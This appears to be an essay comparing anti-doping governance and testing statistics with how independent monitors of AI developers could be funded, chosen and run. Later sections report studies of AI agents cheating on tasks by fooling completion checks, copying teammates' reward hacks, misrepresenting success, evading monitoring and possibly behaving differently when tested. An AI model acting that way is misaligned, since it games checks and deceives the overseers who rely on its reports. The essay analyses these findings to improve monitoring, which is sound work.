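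WADA has so far survived the loss. Bańka said in February 2026 that it was "financially very stable", with a budget that had grown from $36 million in 2020 to about $57 million. Citing remarks carried by Russian state media, Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that by November WADA's risk and audit committee saw its finances as its biggest risk. The board nevertheless approved $56.3 million for 2027, an 8.5% increase on 2026. Most of the rise comes from extra government money and a 3% annual increase in regular contributions.

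WADA ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024, and later left posts unfilled, held meetings online and postponed or dropped projects. It also cut some of the research funding it had planned to award in 2026. Research is easy to postpone because nobody notices right away that a test for a new drug will arrive late. An AI monitor under the same pressure might keep running its existing tests but neglect to check whether they still detect anything.

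Some governments have helped to fill the gap. Kazakhstan gave money for research, according to OCA's *WADA thanks Kazakhstan for additional support* (2026), and WADA's board met in the country's capital that November. This is not improper, but governments can withdraw gifts more easily than dues.

The United States has withheld about 6% of WADA's budget for almost two years. This has damaged WADA's work but has not forced it to accept the audit. Because of it, the United States has also lost its vote, as became clear when WADA changed the rules for the Olympics.

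### Host countries at their own Games

In June 2026 a WADA committee advised keeping host agencies out of planning tests, selecting athletes and managing results. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said athletes should know they would get the same treatment as their rivals from the host country, and that this had "not always been the case", according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026).

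In July, WADA invited comments on a draft rule covering the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports (Xinhua, *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events*, 2026). Its executive committee approved a narrower version in September. From January 2027 a host agency may not plan tests or select athletes at the Olympics and Paralympics, and neither its staff nor other collection officers from the host country may test the home team, unless other arrangements are not reasonably practicable. Federations can decide whether to apply the rule to their own championships. Xiang (2026), in *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, attributes the change to concerns about cost and logistics.

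The host agency can still usefully educate athletes, gather intelligence and work with the police. Local knowledge matters in these jobs, and they carry no danger of a biased choice of whom to test.

The vote was unanimous, but the United States, which hosts the next Summer Games, no longer had a seat. Sara Carter, Gupta's successor at the drug policy office, had written to the IOC's president asking its representatives to vote against the change. She argued that it would raise costs and make it harder to run the "cleanest Olympic Games in history". According to Ma and Wang (2026), writing in Chinese for Xinhua, she also complained that WADA had marked the text confidential and that the United States learned of it only as an observer at a European meeting. That complaint can only concern the final wording, because Carter had already objected to the idea in June, as the Associated Press reported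 in *US drug czar blasts WADA, saying proposed changes could undermine clean sport* (2026).

USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, has a more interesting objection. In the full title of his *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Leaders' Intent*, he accuses those leaders of handing anti-doping "back to sport". Replacing the national agency with a body close to the IOC reduces national bias but increases the risk of capture by sport. Tygart is not neutral, since USADA stands to lose influence in Los Angeles, but whether he is right depends on how independent the replacement is.

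For AI, the rule suggests that a developer's home government should not be the only one to decide how that developer's models are tested. For example, the UK's institute could plan the tests for an American model, while the American institute supplied intelligence and dealt with the company on security. If the US government refused, the rule would need an exception like the Olympic one, preferably with a published reason each time it was used.

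### Two attempts at separation

The International Testing Agency (ITA) is sport's largest attempt to separate testing from the people who promote the events. In 2026 it handled daily anti-doping work for 89 federations and ran programmes at more than 1,000 events, according to its news release *The ITA Foundation Board reviews 2026 activities and approves new strategic plan*.

Each federation decides how much of its testing to hand over. In 2026, cycling's federation extended its arrangement with the ITA to cover results handling, which it had previously excluded. The IOC has a representative on the ITA's board, while WADA has only a non-voting observer. The ITA balanced its budget for the first time in 2024 and was still receiving support from its founding body, according to its *ITA Foundation Board Meeting 30.06.2025 meeting minutes* (2026).

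Its leaders also come from a small circle. The current chair, Jacques Antenen, is a former Swiss police commander who has spent more than 25 years as an auditor and disciplinary expert for sports organisations. According to the International Testing Agency (2025), a panel appointed by WADA vetted him, and Gupta describes him as a former auditor of WADA. His experience is a good reason to appoint him, but it also means that people who might have to criticise one another have often worked together. The same is likely in AI, where few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model.

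The Athletics Integrity Unit, by contrast, monitors only one sport. World Athletics set it up in 2017 after a corruption scandal in which the federation's former president, Lamine Diack, had taken money to help cover up Russian doping cases. The unit has its own board and staff, and it can investigate the sport's officials as well as its athletes. Most of its money still comes from World Athletics. In road running, however, race organisers, shoe companies and athletes' managers, who all profit from the races, also contribute to a shared fund for testing.

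Both bodies are more independent in their daily decisions than in their funding. Independence in daily decisions is still valuable, because a federation president can't easily interfere in a particular case when another organisation holds the file. But he can still argue for a smaller budget next year, and an AI company that signs contracts with its evaluators one at a time can apply the same pressure more quickly.

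### How much one payer matters

WADA's budget gives a sense of how much funding an AI monitor could lose if its funders withheld their contributions. The United States withheld the $3.6 million it owed, about 6% of WADA's planned budget of $57.5 million. If the Olympic movement had also withheld its matching contribution, the gap would have been $7.2 million, or 12.5%.

Suppose five developers equally fund an AI monitor with the same budget as WADA. Each would pay $11.5 million, or 20%. If one stopped paying, the other four would have to pay 25% more to fill the gap. WADA's other funders would have needed to pay less than 7% more to replace the American dues alone. A reserve worth one year's budget would cover the missing American dues for about 16 years and the missing developer's share for five.

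Equal shares are the favourable case. If the levy followed revenue and one company earned half of the group's total, that company would supply half the budget. A funder's influence also depends on more than its share of the budget. The United States also hosts major events, and its companies make up most of the IOC's corporate sponsors, according to Gupta. If a developer left a voluntary scheme, the monitor would have fewer models to monitor as well as less income.

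The $11.5 million should not be an obstacle, since it is modest next to the $100 million a year that a developer would have to spend on training before ARI's plan applied. Developers could pay three years in advance into a fund they can't withdraw from, so the monitor could keep operating through most disputes over a single report.

### Who should pay AI monitors, and who should choose them

| Who pays | Main attraction | Who might steer the monitor | Possible protection |
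|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Funding grows with the work | That developer, by not renewing the contract | Somebody else picks the monitor and sets the fee |
| All developers, through a levy | No developer pays for its own result | The largest payers, or all of them together | The state collects the money, several years ahead |
| Government | It can back the monitor with legal powers | Ministers who want a national company to win | Fixed terms for leaders, and a second country's institute |
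| Philanthropy | No commercial client | Donors with strong views or shares in AI companies | Published donations and a limit on each donor's share |

A levy that the state collects from developers looks like the best main source of funding, because the companies that create the risk pay for the monitoring and can't withdraw the money after a bad report. Government money would be better for checks that involve classified information. Philanthropy is a useful supplement for funding groups that investigate what the official monitor has overlooked, but donors can lose interest or have financial ties to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for much AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic.

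Who chooses the monitor may matter as much as who pays. There is good experimental evidence on this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

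The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model is likely to deceive its users. But the old system in Gujarat closely resembles the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

Developers have reasonable arguments for choosing who evaluates them. They know which evaluators understand biology or computer security, and they have to trust outsiders with valuable secrets. A public body could address most of these concerns by listing qualified evaluators, assigning one to each developer for a fixed number of years, and letting the developer object on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

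A licence shows that an evaluator has met a minimum standard, and the state can revoke it if the evaluator is careless. But licensing doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed firm. Strict licence conditions could also shut out small specialist groups while evaluators are scarce.

Supporters of private verifiers expect them to hire technical staff at salaries that governments can't match, and to improve their methods as they compete for work. But the case for private verifiers is weak while developers choose them, because a verifier can then win business by being quick and agreeable. The case becomes fairly strong if a public body assigns the work instead and repeats a sample of the tests, because a verifier then does better by being accurate.

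A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, would both set the rules and check compliance, and it could change technical rules faster than a legislature. Every member would also have a reason to want the others checked. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of them matter much to its budget, while an AI version might have six members. They would be setting rules for themselves and a few direct rivals, and they could all benefit from a low standard. Such a body would need a majority of directors from outside the industry and a government agency able to overrule it. Even then, it would resemble the IOC of the 1990s more than WADA.

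Evaluators mostly set their own rules about money. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Credits are less harmful than a fee, but an evaluator that can't afford its experiments without them still depends on the developer. Financial auditing has stricter rules. In the United States, an accounting firm and the staff on an audit can't own shares in the client, and the fee can't depend on the result.

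AI evaluators could adopt both of these prohibitions at once. The ban on shares should extend to options and promised jobs, because many people in the field have worked for a developer or may want to. Evaluators should publish what they receive from each company, including credits valued at list price. A waiting period of a year or two before former employees assess their old employer would deal with the worst conflicts. Banning all former employees would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

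### How capture shows

A captured monitor can still publish reports and hold board meetings, so the signs of capture are mostly in the pattern of its decisions. The most useful comparison is between similar cases with different payers. If a monitor gives one developer three extra weeks to fix a problem and reports another immediately, it should be able to explain why. With so few developers, there will never be enough cases for statistical analysis, so it is important for the monitor to record its reasons when it makes each decision.

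Changes between a draft and its final version also deserve attention. The draft of WADA's host-agency rule covered world championships, but the approved version did not, and cost is a plausible explanation. If an AI monitor's drafts always became weaker after developers read them, there would be more reason to suspect the developers' influence, especially if the monitor kept the drafts secret.

It is also a warning sign if the board learns about important decisions from the press, as Gupta says happened at WADA, or if the monitor puts more effort into fighting its critics than answering them. WADA sued USADA for defamation and filed an ethics complaint against Gupta's office, both without its governing bodies' approval, according to Gupta. It withdrew the lawsuit, and the complaint failed. Critics can be wrong or self-interested, and an organisation may defend its reputation, but suing the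 agency that complains most will make other agencies hesitate to raise concerns.

The clearest sign that an AI monitor is too lenient with the companies that pay it would be a long run of reports that never delayed a release, changed a safeguard or embarrassed one of those companies. That could also mean the developers were careful, so somebody outside the monitor should check by repeating a few of the tests, starting with the models of whichever developer pays the most.

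## Plan the tests and read a negative result

Fewer than one in a hundred anti-doping samples leads to a violation. That figure alone doesn't show whether few athletes dope or the tests miss most of those who do. Similarly, if an AI monitor runs a model many times and sees nothing wrong, it has to know how likely its tests were to find an existing problem before it can be reassured.

### The official figures

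From 2013 to 2019, anti-doping organisations collected 1,640,999 samples, and positive tests led to 10,759 violations, or 0.66% of samples. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024) takes this count from WADA's reports, excluding samples used only to track an athlete's blood values over time. Lauritzen and Solheim, who have doubts about the figures, both work for Norway's national anti-doping agency.

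Anti-doping agencies have tested more without finding proportionately more doping. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of samples per year rose by 35%, from 206,391 to 278,047, while positive tests rose by only 6%, from 2,549 to 2,702. The share of samples testing positive fell from 1.24% to 0.97%. After a drop during the pandemic, the number of samples reached 288,865 in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. That year 0.80% were positive, up from 0.77% in 2022.

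National figures vary much more. In 2024, India's agency collected 7,113 samples, of which 260 tested positive (Dawn, 2025, *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year*). China tested 24,214 samples and found 43 positives (Srivastava, 2025, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*), so India's rate was about 20 times China's. The following year, China's agency reported 28 violations from 32,697 samples (CHINADA, 2026).

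India may well have more doping, but its agency may also be better at choosing whom to test, or its athletes may use older drugs that laboratories detect easily. A country whose athletes used only undetectable drugs would appear to have the least doping.

Retests of stored samples give direct evidence that doping tests miss people. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) reports that laboratories retested about 1,100 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics with newer methods and by 2017 had caught about 100 athletes. The IOC chose which samples to retest, so the resulting figure of roughly 9% is not a rate for all Olympians, but that is still a lot of false negatives from two of the most closely watched events in sport.

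### Asking the athletes

Surveys can reveal doping that tests miss, if athletes believe that admitting it can't hurt them. The randomised-response method tries to make admitting it safe by mixing the question about doping with a harmless one.

In a version that researchers working with WADA used in 2011, each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw a yes or no but couldn't tell which question it answered.

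They could still estimate the rate for the whole group, because they knew roughly how many people would get each question. Out of 1,000 athletes, about 330 would get the birthday question, and half of those, 165, would say yes. If 457 athletes said yes altogether, the other 292 must have come from the 670 who got the doping question, a rate of 43.6%.

This was the team's actual estimate for the 2011 athletics World Championships in South Korea. Its estimate for the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar was 57.1%. The two surveys covered 2,167 athletes. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports that official tests at the same events were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%.

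The comparison makes the tests look somewhat worse than they are, because the survey asked about a whole year, while a urine test covers only the days or weeks for which a drug leaves traces. An athlete who stopped early enough could truthfully report doping in the survey and still test negative. Some athletes may also have misunderstood the survey instructions or guessed. After allowing for such problems, the researchers settled on "at least" 30% and 45%.

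The team had also tried another method at the same events, showing athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asking only how many were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) published the results much later in *Hidden figures*, with far lower estimates of 21.2% for the World Championships and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games. These lower figures came from different questions, though at least one later paper called this a reanalysis of the original data. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, point out that nobody had reanalysed the original answers.

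Both sides are defending their own work, since Rolf Ulrich led the original study and Andrea Petróczi led the team that devised the counting method. Ulrich's best evidence is a control question about vitamins and other supplements. The counting method estimated that 8.6% of athletes used them, whereas other studies of elite athletes find around 70%. He and his colleagues suspect athletes lost count because they had to keep the tally in their heads. A model that allows for undercounting raises the two doping estimates to 36.7% and 39.9%.

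Petróczi and colleagues reply that a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Most surveys that use indirect questions put the rate of doping between 0 and 25%, and in some of them up to 40% of athletes seem to have ignored the instructions.

The supplement result makes 10.6% hard to believe, but it doesn't show that 57.1% is right. Even the lower estimate for the World Championships is about 40 times the rate of positive tests there.

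Blood values offer a check that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. Chlebowska and colleagues cite estimates that 18% of athletes at an international athletics competition in 2011 and 15% at another in 2013 had manipulated their blood. An earlier study put the average at 14%, with rates varying from 1% to 48% between groups of athletes, mostly by nationality. These figures cover only blood doping, so total doping was presumably higher.

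American athletes reported much less doping. In an anonymous online survey in 2020, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues asked 1,398 of them directly about each category of banned substance and method (*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, 2024). Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported some use in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. Only 1.1% reported using anabolic drugs such as steroids, while 4.2% reported using cannabis in competition. In 2021 the US Anti-Doping Agency tested 3,229 athletes, and about 1% received a sanction.

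These surveys produced different rates partly because they measured different things. A rate that includes cannabis is not comparable with one for blood doping, and the temptation to dope is greater at a world championship than at most national events. The way researchers ask also greatly affects the results. When they asked elite German athletes directly, 0.2% admitted doping, compared with 6.8% under randomised response. In another study that Petróczi and colleagues describe, the counting method gave an estimate of 12.8% and a version of the birthday question gave 55.4% for the same participants.

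Nobody knows the prevalence of doping, meaning the share of athletes who break the rules, to within ten percentage points. Anyone planning tests therefore has to try several values for prevalence and see how much their conclusions change.

### How much five clean tests prove

Suppose a single test has a 20% chance of catching an athlete who is doping. This chance is the test's sensitivity, *s*. It has to account for every way the test can miss doping, including an officer arriving too late or a dose being too small for the laboratory to detect.

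One test misses the athlete with probability 1 − *s*. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next, *n* tests all miss with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With a sensitivity of 20%, five tests all miss with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so they catch a doper 67% of the time.

That is the chance of catching somebody who is guilty. After five negative results, the more useful figure is the chance that the athlete is guilty anyway, and this depends on prevalence as well. Take 1,000 athletes, of whom 200 dope. Five tests each will catch about 134 of the 200 and miss 66. The 800 clean athletes all test negative too, if false positives are rare enough to ignore. That leaves 866 athletes with five clean tests, of whom 66, or 7.6%, are doping. In general, with prevalence *p*, the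 probability of guilt after *n* negatives is

*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ ÷ (*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

The result depends a good deal on the assumed share of athletes who dope. If 10% dope, an athlete with five clean tests has a 3.5% chance of doping, and if 40% dope, the chance is 18%. The sensitivity of the test matters at least as much, as the following table shows for a prevalence of 20%.

| Clean tests | Still guilty if each test catches 20% | Still guilty if each test catches 5% | Still guilty if the method is undetectable |
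|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 19.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 16.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 8.2% | 20% |

Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that uncovering all doping would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete per year, which they consider unaffordable and ethically doubtful. No number of imperfect tests is certain to catch everyone, but if "all" means 95%, the formula gives 16 tests if each test has a sensitivity of about 17%, and 50 tests if each has a sensitivity of about 6%.

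The last column of the table is the most important. If the laboratory has no method for detecting a drug, as with EPO in the 1990s, more testing will not find it. In practice, a planner will face some doping methods that tests can detect and some that they can't, and an average sensitivity doesn't show this difference.

If half of the 200 dopers use something that each test catches 40% of the time, and the other half use something no test can detect, the average sensitivity is still 20%. After 20 tests per athlete, the agency will have caught almost everyone in the first half and nobody in the second. Of the 900 athletes who never tested positive, 100 are doping, or 11%, while the simple formula gives 0.3%. The agency would then do better to spend its money on a new laboratory method than on more samples.

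### Testing to deter and testing to catch

Deterring doping takes far fewer tests than reliably detecting it. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that athletes are deterred only if they see at least a 30% chance of punishment. If each test has a sensitivity of 20%, two tests a year are enough, since they catch a doper 36% of the time, while a 95% chance of detection would take 14. Deterrence depends on the risk athletes perceive, however, and they know about the laboratories' weaknesses. When Westmattelmann and colleagues asked 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate 14 anti-doping measures, better detection methods came first.

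To deter doping, an agency should spread its tests so that every athlete expects one, but to catch dopers it should concentrate on athletes flagged by a tip-off, strange blood values or a suspicious jump in performance. Lauritzen and Solheim would pay for more of this intelligence work by testing less in low-risk sports and among athletes with long clean records. But an athlete using an undetectable method would also have a long clean record, so the agency should still pick some athletes at random.

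Random selection is also the only way for an agency to estimate what share of all its athletes would test positive. Targeted tests should find a higher share. If the agency combines the two kinds of test, its rate of positives will rise when its intelligence improves and fall when it adds routine tests, even if the athletes' behavior hasn't changed.

Counting athletes instead of samples can change the reported rate just as much. In an example from Lauritzen and Solheim, 20 athletes provide 200 samples in a year, and one sample is positive. The rate is 0.5% per sample but 5% per athlete, and the second figure is closer to what people usually want to know. In 2024 the ITA collected more than 44,400 samples from over 17,200 athletes and processed 532 potential violations. That is about 1.2 for every 100 samples and 3.1 for every 100 athletes, though some of the cases may not have come from a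 test.

A fall in positive tests can have more than one explanation. The international weightlifting federation, IWF (2026), had 28 positive tests in 2023, 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025, even though it tested more lifters in 2025 (1,150) than in 2024 (1,078). Testing may have deterred lifters from doping in a sport with a bad history of it, or the remaining dopers may have found better ways to avoid detection. Repeating an anonymous survey every few years and retesting stored samples would help to distinguish between these explanations.

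### Counting how often a model cheats

Monitors of AI developers can at least repeat their tests cheaply. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling the automatic check that decides whether the work is finished. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 0.8%, the lowest of 20 models.

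If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the detection formula would apply with *s* = 0.008. A monitor would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one cheat in 25 runs, and about a 91% chance in 300 runs. So a monitor with time for only 25 runs would most likely see no cheating, even though the model would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

Solving the same formula for the rate gives the highest rate of cheating that is still plausible after a clean result. A model that cheated in 11% of its runs would still produce 25 clean runs about one time in 20, so 25 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates the limit.

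However, Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which weakens the assumption that every run is alike. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A monitor that left out that scenario could do 300 runs, or 3,000, and find nothing. The missing scenario is like a drug the laboratory can't test for. A monitor that has already repeated each scenario many times will usually learn more from writing a new one than from repeating the old ones again.

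The small number of repetitions also leaves wide margins of error. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can distinguish it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, but small differences among the best models mean little.

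#### When runs affect one another

One AI agent's cheating can lead others to cheat, a failure of independence with no close parallel in urine testing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

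This causes two errors for a monitor. If it tests agents one at a time but customers use them in teams, its estimate of the cheating rate will be too low. If it tests a team of 300 agents that share a record of their work, it can't count them as 300 independent runs, because one early cheat can set off many others and a lucky start can prevent them. It should count the team as one observation and run many teams. To estimate the rate for agents working alone, it needs runs that share no memory or messages.

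#### When the monitor misses the cheat

A monitor can miss cheating that happens in front of it. The chance of catching an agent in any one run is therefore the rate at which it cheats multiplied by the chance that the monitor recognises the cheating. If the monitor recognises only half of all cheats, the chance of catching GPT-6.2 Astra at least once in 300 runs is 70%, compared with 91% if it recognises all of them.

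The measured rate of cheating can depend greatly on how carefully someone reads the records. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that an earlier government audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity test, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. His team audited 1,518 runs one by one and found that, under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The comparison is rough because the three audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, but the differences between models would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size.

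The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) handles the problem well. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff used an AI monitor to read the records and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how often it missed one. AISI presents the results as lower bounds. All five models attempted to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. The highest rate was GPT-5.4's, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

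These results reverse the lesson about samples and athletes. All five models cheated, so the rate per model doesn't help anyone choose between them. The rate per run is more informative, provided the monitor also reports how serious the cheating was. Looking up an answer should not count the same as attacking the computer running the test.

#### Is there an AI counterpart to the surveys?

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for an anonymous survey. AISI found that models often failed to acknowledge their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

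Records of real use are more promising because they don't depend on the monitor's choice of scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the work of Transluce, the non-profit that ran the study, so they may not represent ordinary customers. Developers hold far more records and could let a monitor sample them at random, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

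Randomised response might also work on a developer's staff. A monitor could ask whether they knew of a safety result that someone had changed or left out in the past year, without learning which of them did. The method needs many respondents, though, because the harmless question adds noise. With 500 staff and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Such a survey could expose a common practice but would probably miss one that only a few people knew about.

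### What to publish beside "nothing found"

An AI monitor should plan routine and targeted tests separately, as anti-doping agencies should. Every new release could go through the same broad set of scenarios, so that developers always expect a check and the results are comparable over time. The monitor would keep the rest of its budget for particular suspicions, such as a type of cheating that customers have reported. A targeted test that finds nothing is weak evidence about the model's average behaviour, but it is useful evidence against the suspicion if the monitor ran it often enough.

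A clean result should come with enough detail for a reader to work out what the tests could have missed. Suppose a monitor ran each of 25 scenarios 12 times and saw no cheating. It could report 300 separate runs with no cheating detected, and add that its method of reading the records had caught 45 of 50 known examples. Allowing for that miss rate, the true average rate of cheating across these scenarios is probably below 1.1%, but the rate for any single scenario, with only 12 runs, could still be above 20%.

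The report should also give the exact version of the model, the tools it had and whether the agents could see one another's work. It should list the situations that the monitor wanted to test but couldn't, and explain why, because no calculation from the other runs can fill those gaps. If the monitor stopped a test early or repeated one after a problem, it should also publish the discarded runs. Otherwise it could keep repeating the test until it got 300 clean runs and report only those.

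These calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it recognises a test and avoids cheating there, the sensitivity may be close to zero no matter how many runs the monitor does.

The monitor also can't publish everything. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking their quality. A second monitor could inspect the scenarios in confidence and publish its opinion, including its own estimate of how much they would miss.

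## Keep tests from being prepared for

Athletes who know when a tester will come, or what the laboratory can detect, have a good chance of passing while doped. Anti-doping agencies respond by testing without notice, comparing each athlete's blood values with earlier ones, and keeping samples to retest when laboratories have better methods. Monitors of AI developers could adapt all three methods, although the model, as well as its developer, may prepare for a test.

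### How doped athletes pass

The benefit of a drug can outlast its traces, so an athlete who gains muscle while taking one and then stops may still have the muscle at a championship but test clean. Championship dates are known in advance, which makes those tests the easiest to plan for, but they still catch people. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 565 sanctions between 2008 and 2019, 396 of which followed a test at a competition.

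Even a well-timed test will miss a drug that the laboratory isn't looking for. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) describes an anonymous survey in which 68% of the track and field athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics said they had taken anabolic steroids beforehand. Munich had no official steroid tests, which the IOC introduced four years later.

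In the best-known case of an unknown drug, athletes connected with the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO) in California used tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that a clandestine laboratory had designed for doping. No anti-doping laboratory knew THG existed. It came to light in 2003 because a coach sent the US authorities a syringe with traces of it, according to *The Olympics and harm reduction?*. Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles identified the substance and developed a test. The British sprinter Dwain Chambers then tested positive and received a two-year ban.

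More testing would not have helped without the syringe. Kayser and colleagues worry that tests may catch only the athletes who don't have the best chemists. They note that at the Athens Olympics a year later, athletes from countries with less scientific support were using stanozolol, an old steroid that laboratories could easily detect.

One loophole can also change how a whole field of competitors behaves. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) models equally good athletes who each decide whether to dope. In the simplest case, every step up the ranking is worth the same extra prize, and every doper faces the same expected penalty (the chance of exposure multiplied by its cost). Either everyone dopes or nobody does, depending on whether the gain outweighs that penalty. A new undetectable drug lowers the expected penalty for all of them at once,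 so it can shift the whole field from clean to doped. Real prizes rise more steeply near the top, and with such prizes the model allows almost any mixture of clean and doped athletes.

### Testing without notice

Testers need to know where athletes are to surprise them at home or in training. Leading athletes therefore belong to a registered testing pool and tell the authorities where they will sleep and train each day, including a one-hour slot when they will be available for testing. Three failures to provide this information or be available in that slot within twelve months count as a violation, so athletes cannot keep avoiding tests by not answering the door.

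The rule on missed tests can end an athlete's season without any evidence of doping. Becket (2026), in *It was never my intention to violate anti-doping rules*, reports that the International Testing Agency banned the cyclist Daria Pikulik, an Olympic silver medallist, for 18 months over missed tests, and that she also lost results. She may well be telling the truth about her intentions, but if the agency accepted lack of intent as an excuse from her, it would have to accept it from every athlete.

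The main burden of this system on athletes is the loss of privacy. Kayser and colleagues wrote that such tracking would be unacceptable anywhere else "except, perhaps, imprisonment". For *Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, Shelley, Thrower and Petróczi (2021) interviewed 11 elite British distance runners, nine of whom had been in a testing pool. The runners thought that anti-doping was ineffective at preventing doping and that countries applied it unevenly. If testers rarely visit one country's training camps, its athletes have less to fear from unannounced tests than their rivals do.

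A single official can also compromise unannounced testing. An independent investigation found that Tamás Aján, who led the international weightlifting federation for two decades, had breached the confidentiality of planned test dates. This may have given some countries or athletes advance warning, according to Kolliari-Turner and colleagues. Even when test dates stay secret, athletes can pass by using a drug that the tests can't detect, such as THG before 2003.

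### Comparing athletes with themselves

The athlete biological passport detects the effects of doping rather than the drug itself, so it can catch someone using a substance that laboratories don't know. An agency takes blood samples over months and years and records values such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Software uses the athlete's earlier results to calculate the expected range for the next one. If a result falls outside that range, experts consider whether doping explains the change better than illness, a stay at altitude or a fault in handling the sample.

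If an agency treated any man with more than 17 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood as suspicious, an athlete who normally has 14 could raise his level to 16 and pass. Compared with his own earlier results, though, 16 would look suspicious, because he has never been near it before. The Finnish skier with the inherited mutation might fail the general limit every time, but his results would look normal beside his earlier ones.

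The agency needs several samples before the range is narrow enough to be useful, and each one requires another visit and blood test. Small changes can stay within the range. If an athlete was already doping when the record began, the baseline is wrong.

Athletes can also dispute an abnormal pattern more easily than a banned drug found in a sample. The Japanese race walker Koki Ikeda got CAS to annul a suspension based on anomalies in his passport (Silva, 2026, *Marchador japonês consegue anular suspensão por doping junto ao CAS*). An agency can avoid much of the risk of losing such a case by retesting the athlete soon after an odd result, and bringing a case on the pattern alone only when the pattern is very clear.

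Athletes' results can serve as a baseline too. *Identification of doping suspicions through artificial intelligence-powered analysis on athlete’s performance passport* applies the idea to women's weightlifting, a suitable sport because each result is an exact number of kilograms and analysts can adjust for age and body weight. Because athletes train to improve, a sudden improvement is weaker evidence of doping than a change in the blood.

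### Keeping samples for ten years

Laboratories can store urine samples and retest them when better methods are developed. According to Wassong, official figures by 2013 showed only 14 positive tests from the 2008 Beijing Olympics and 11 from London in 2012, including the retests done by then. Laboratories later learned to look for steroid breakdown products that stay in the body much longer. When they retested samples from the two Games, they caught 61 of the 515 weightlifters who had competed, including 34 medalists.

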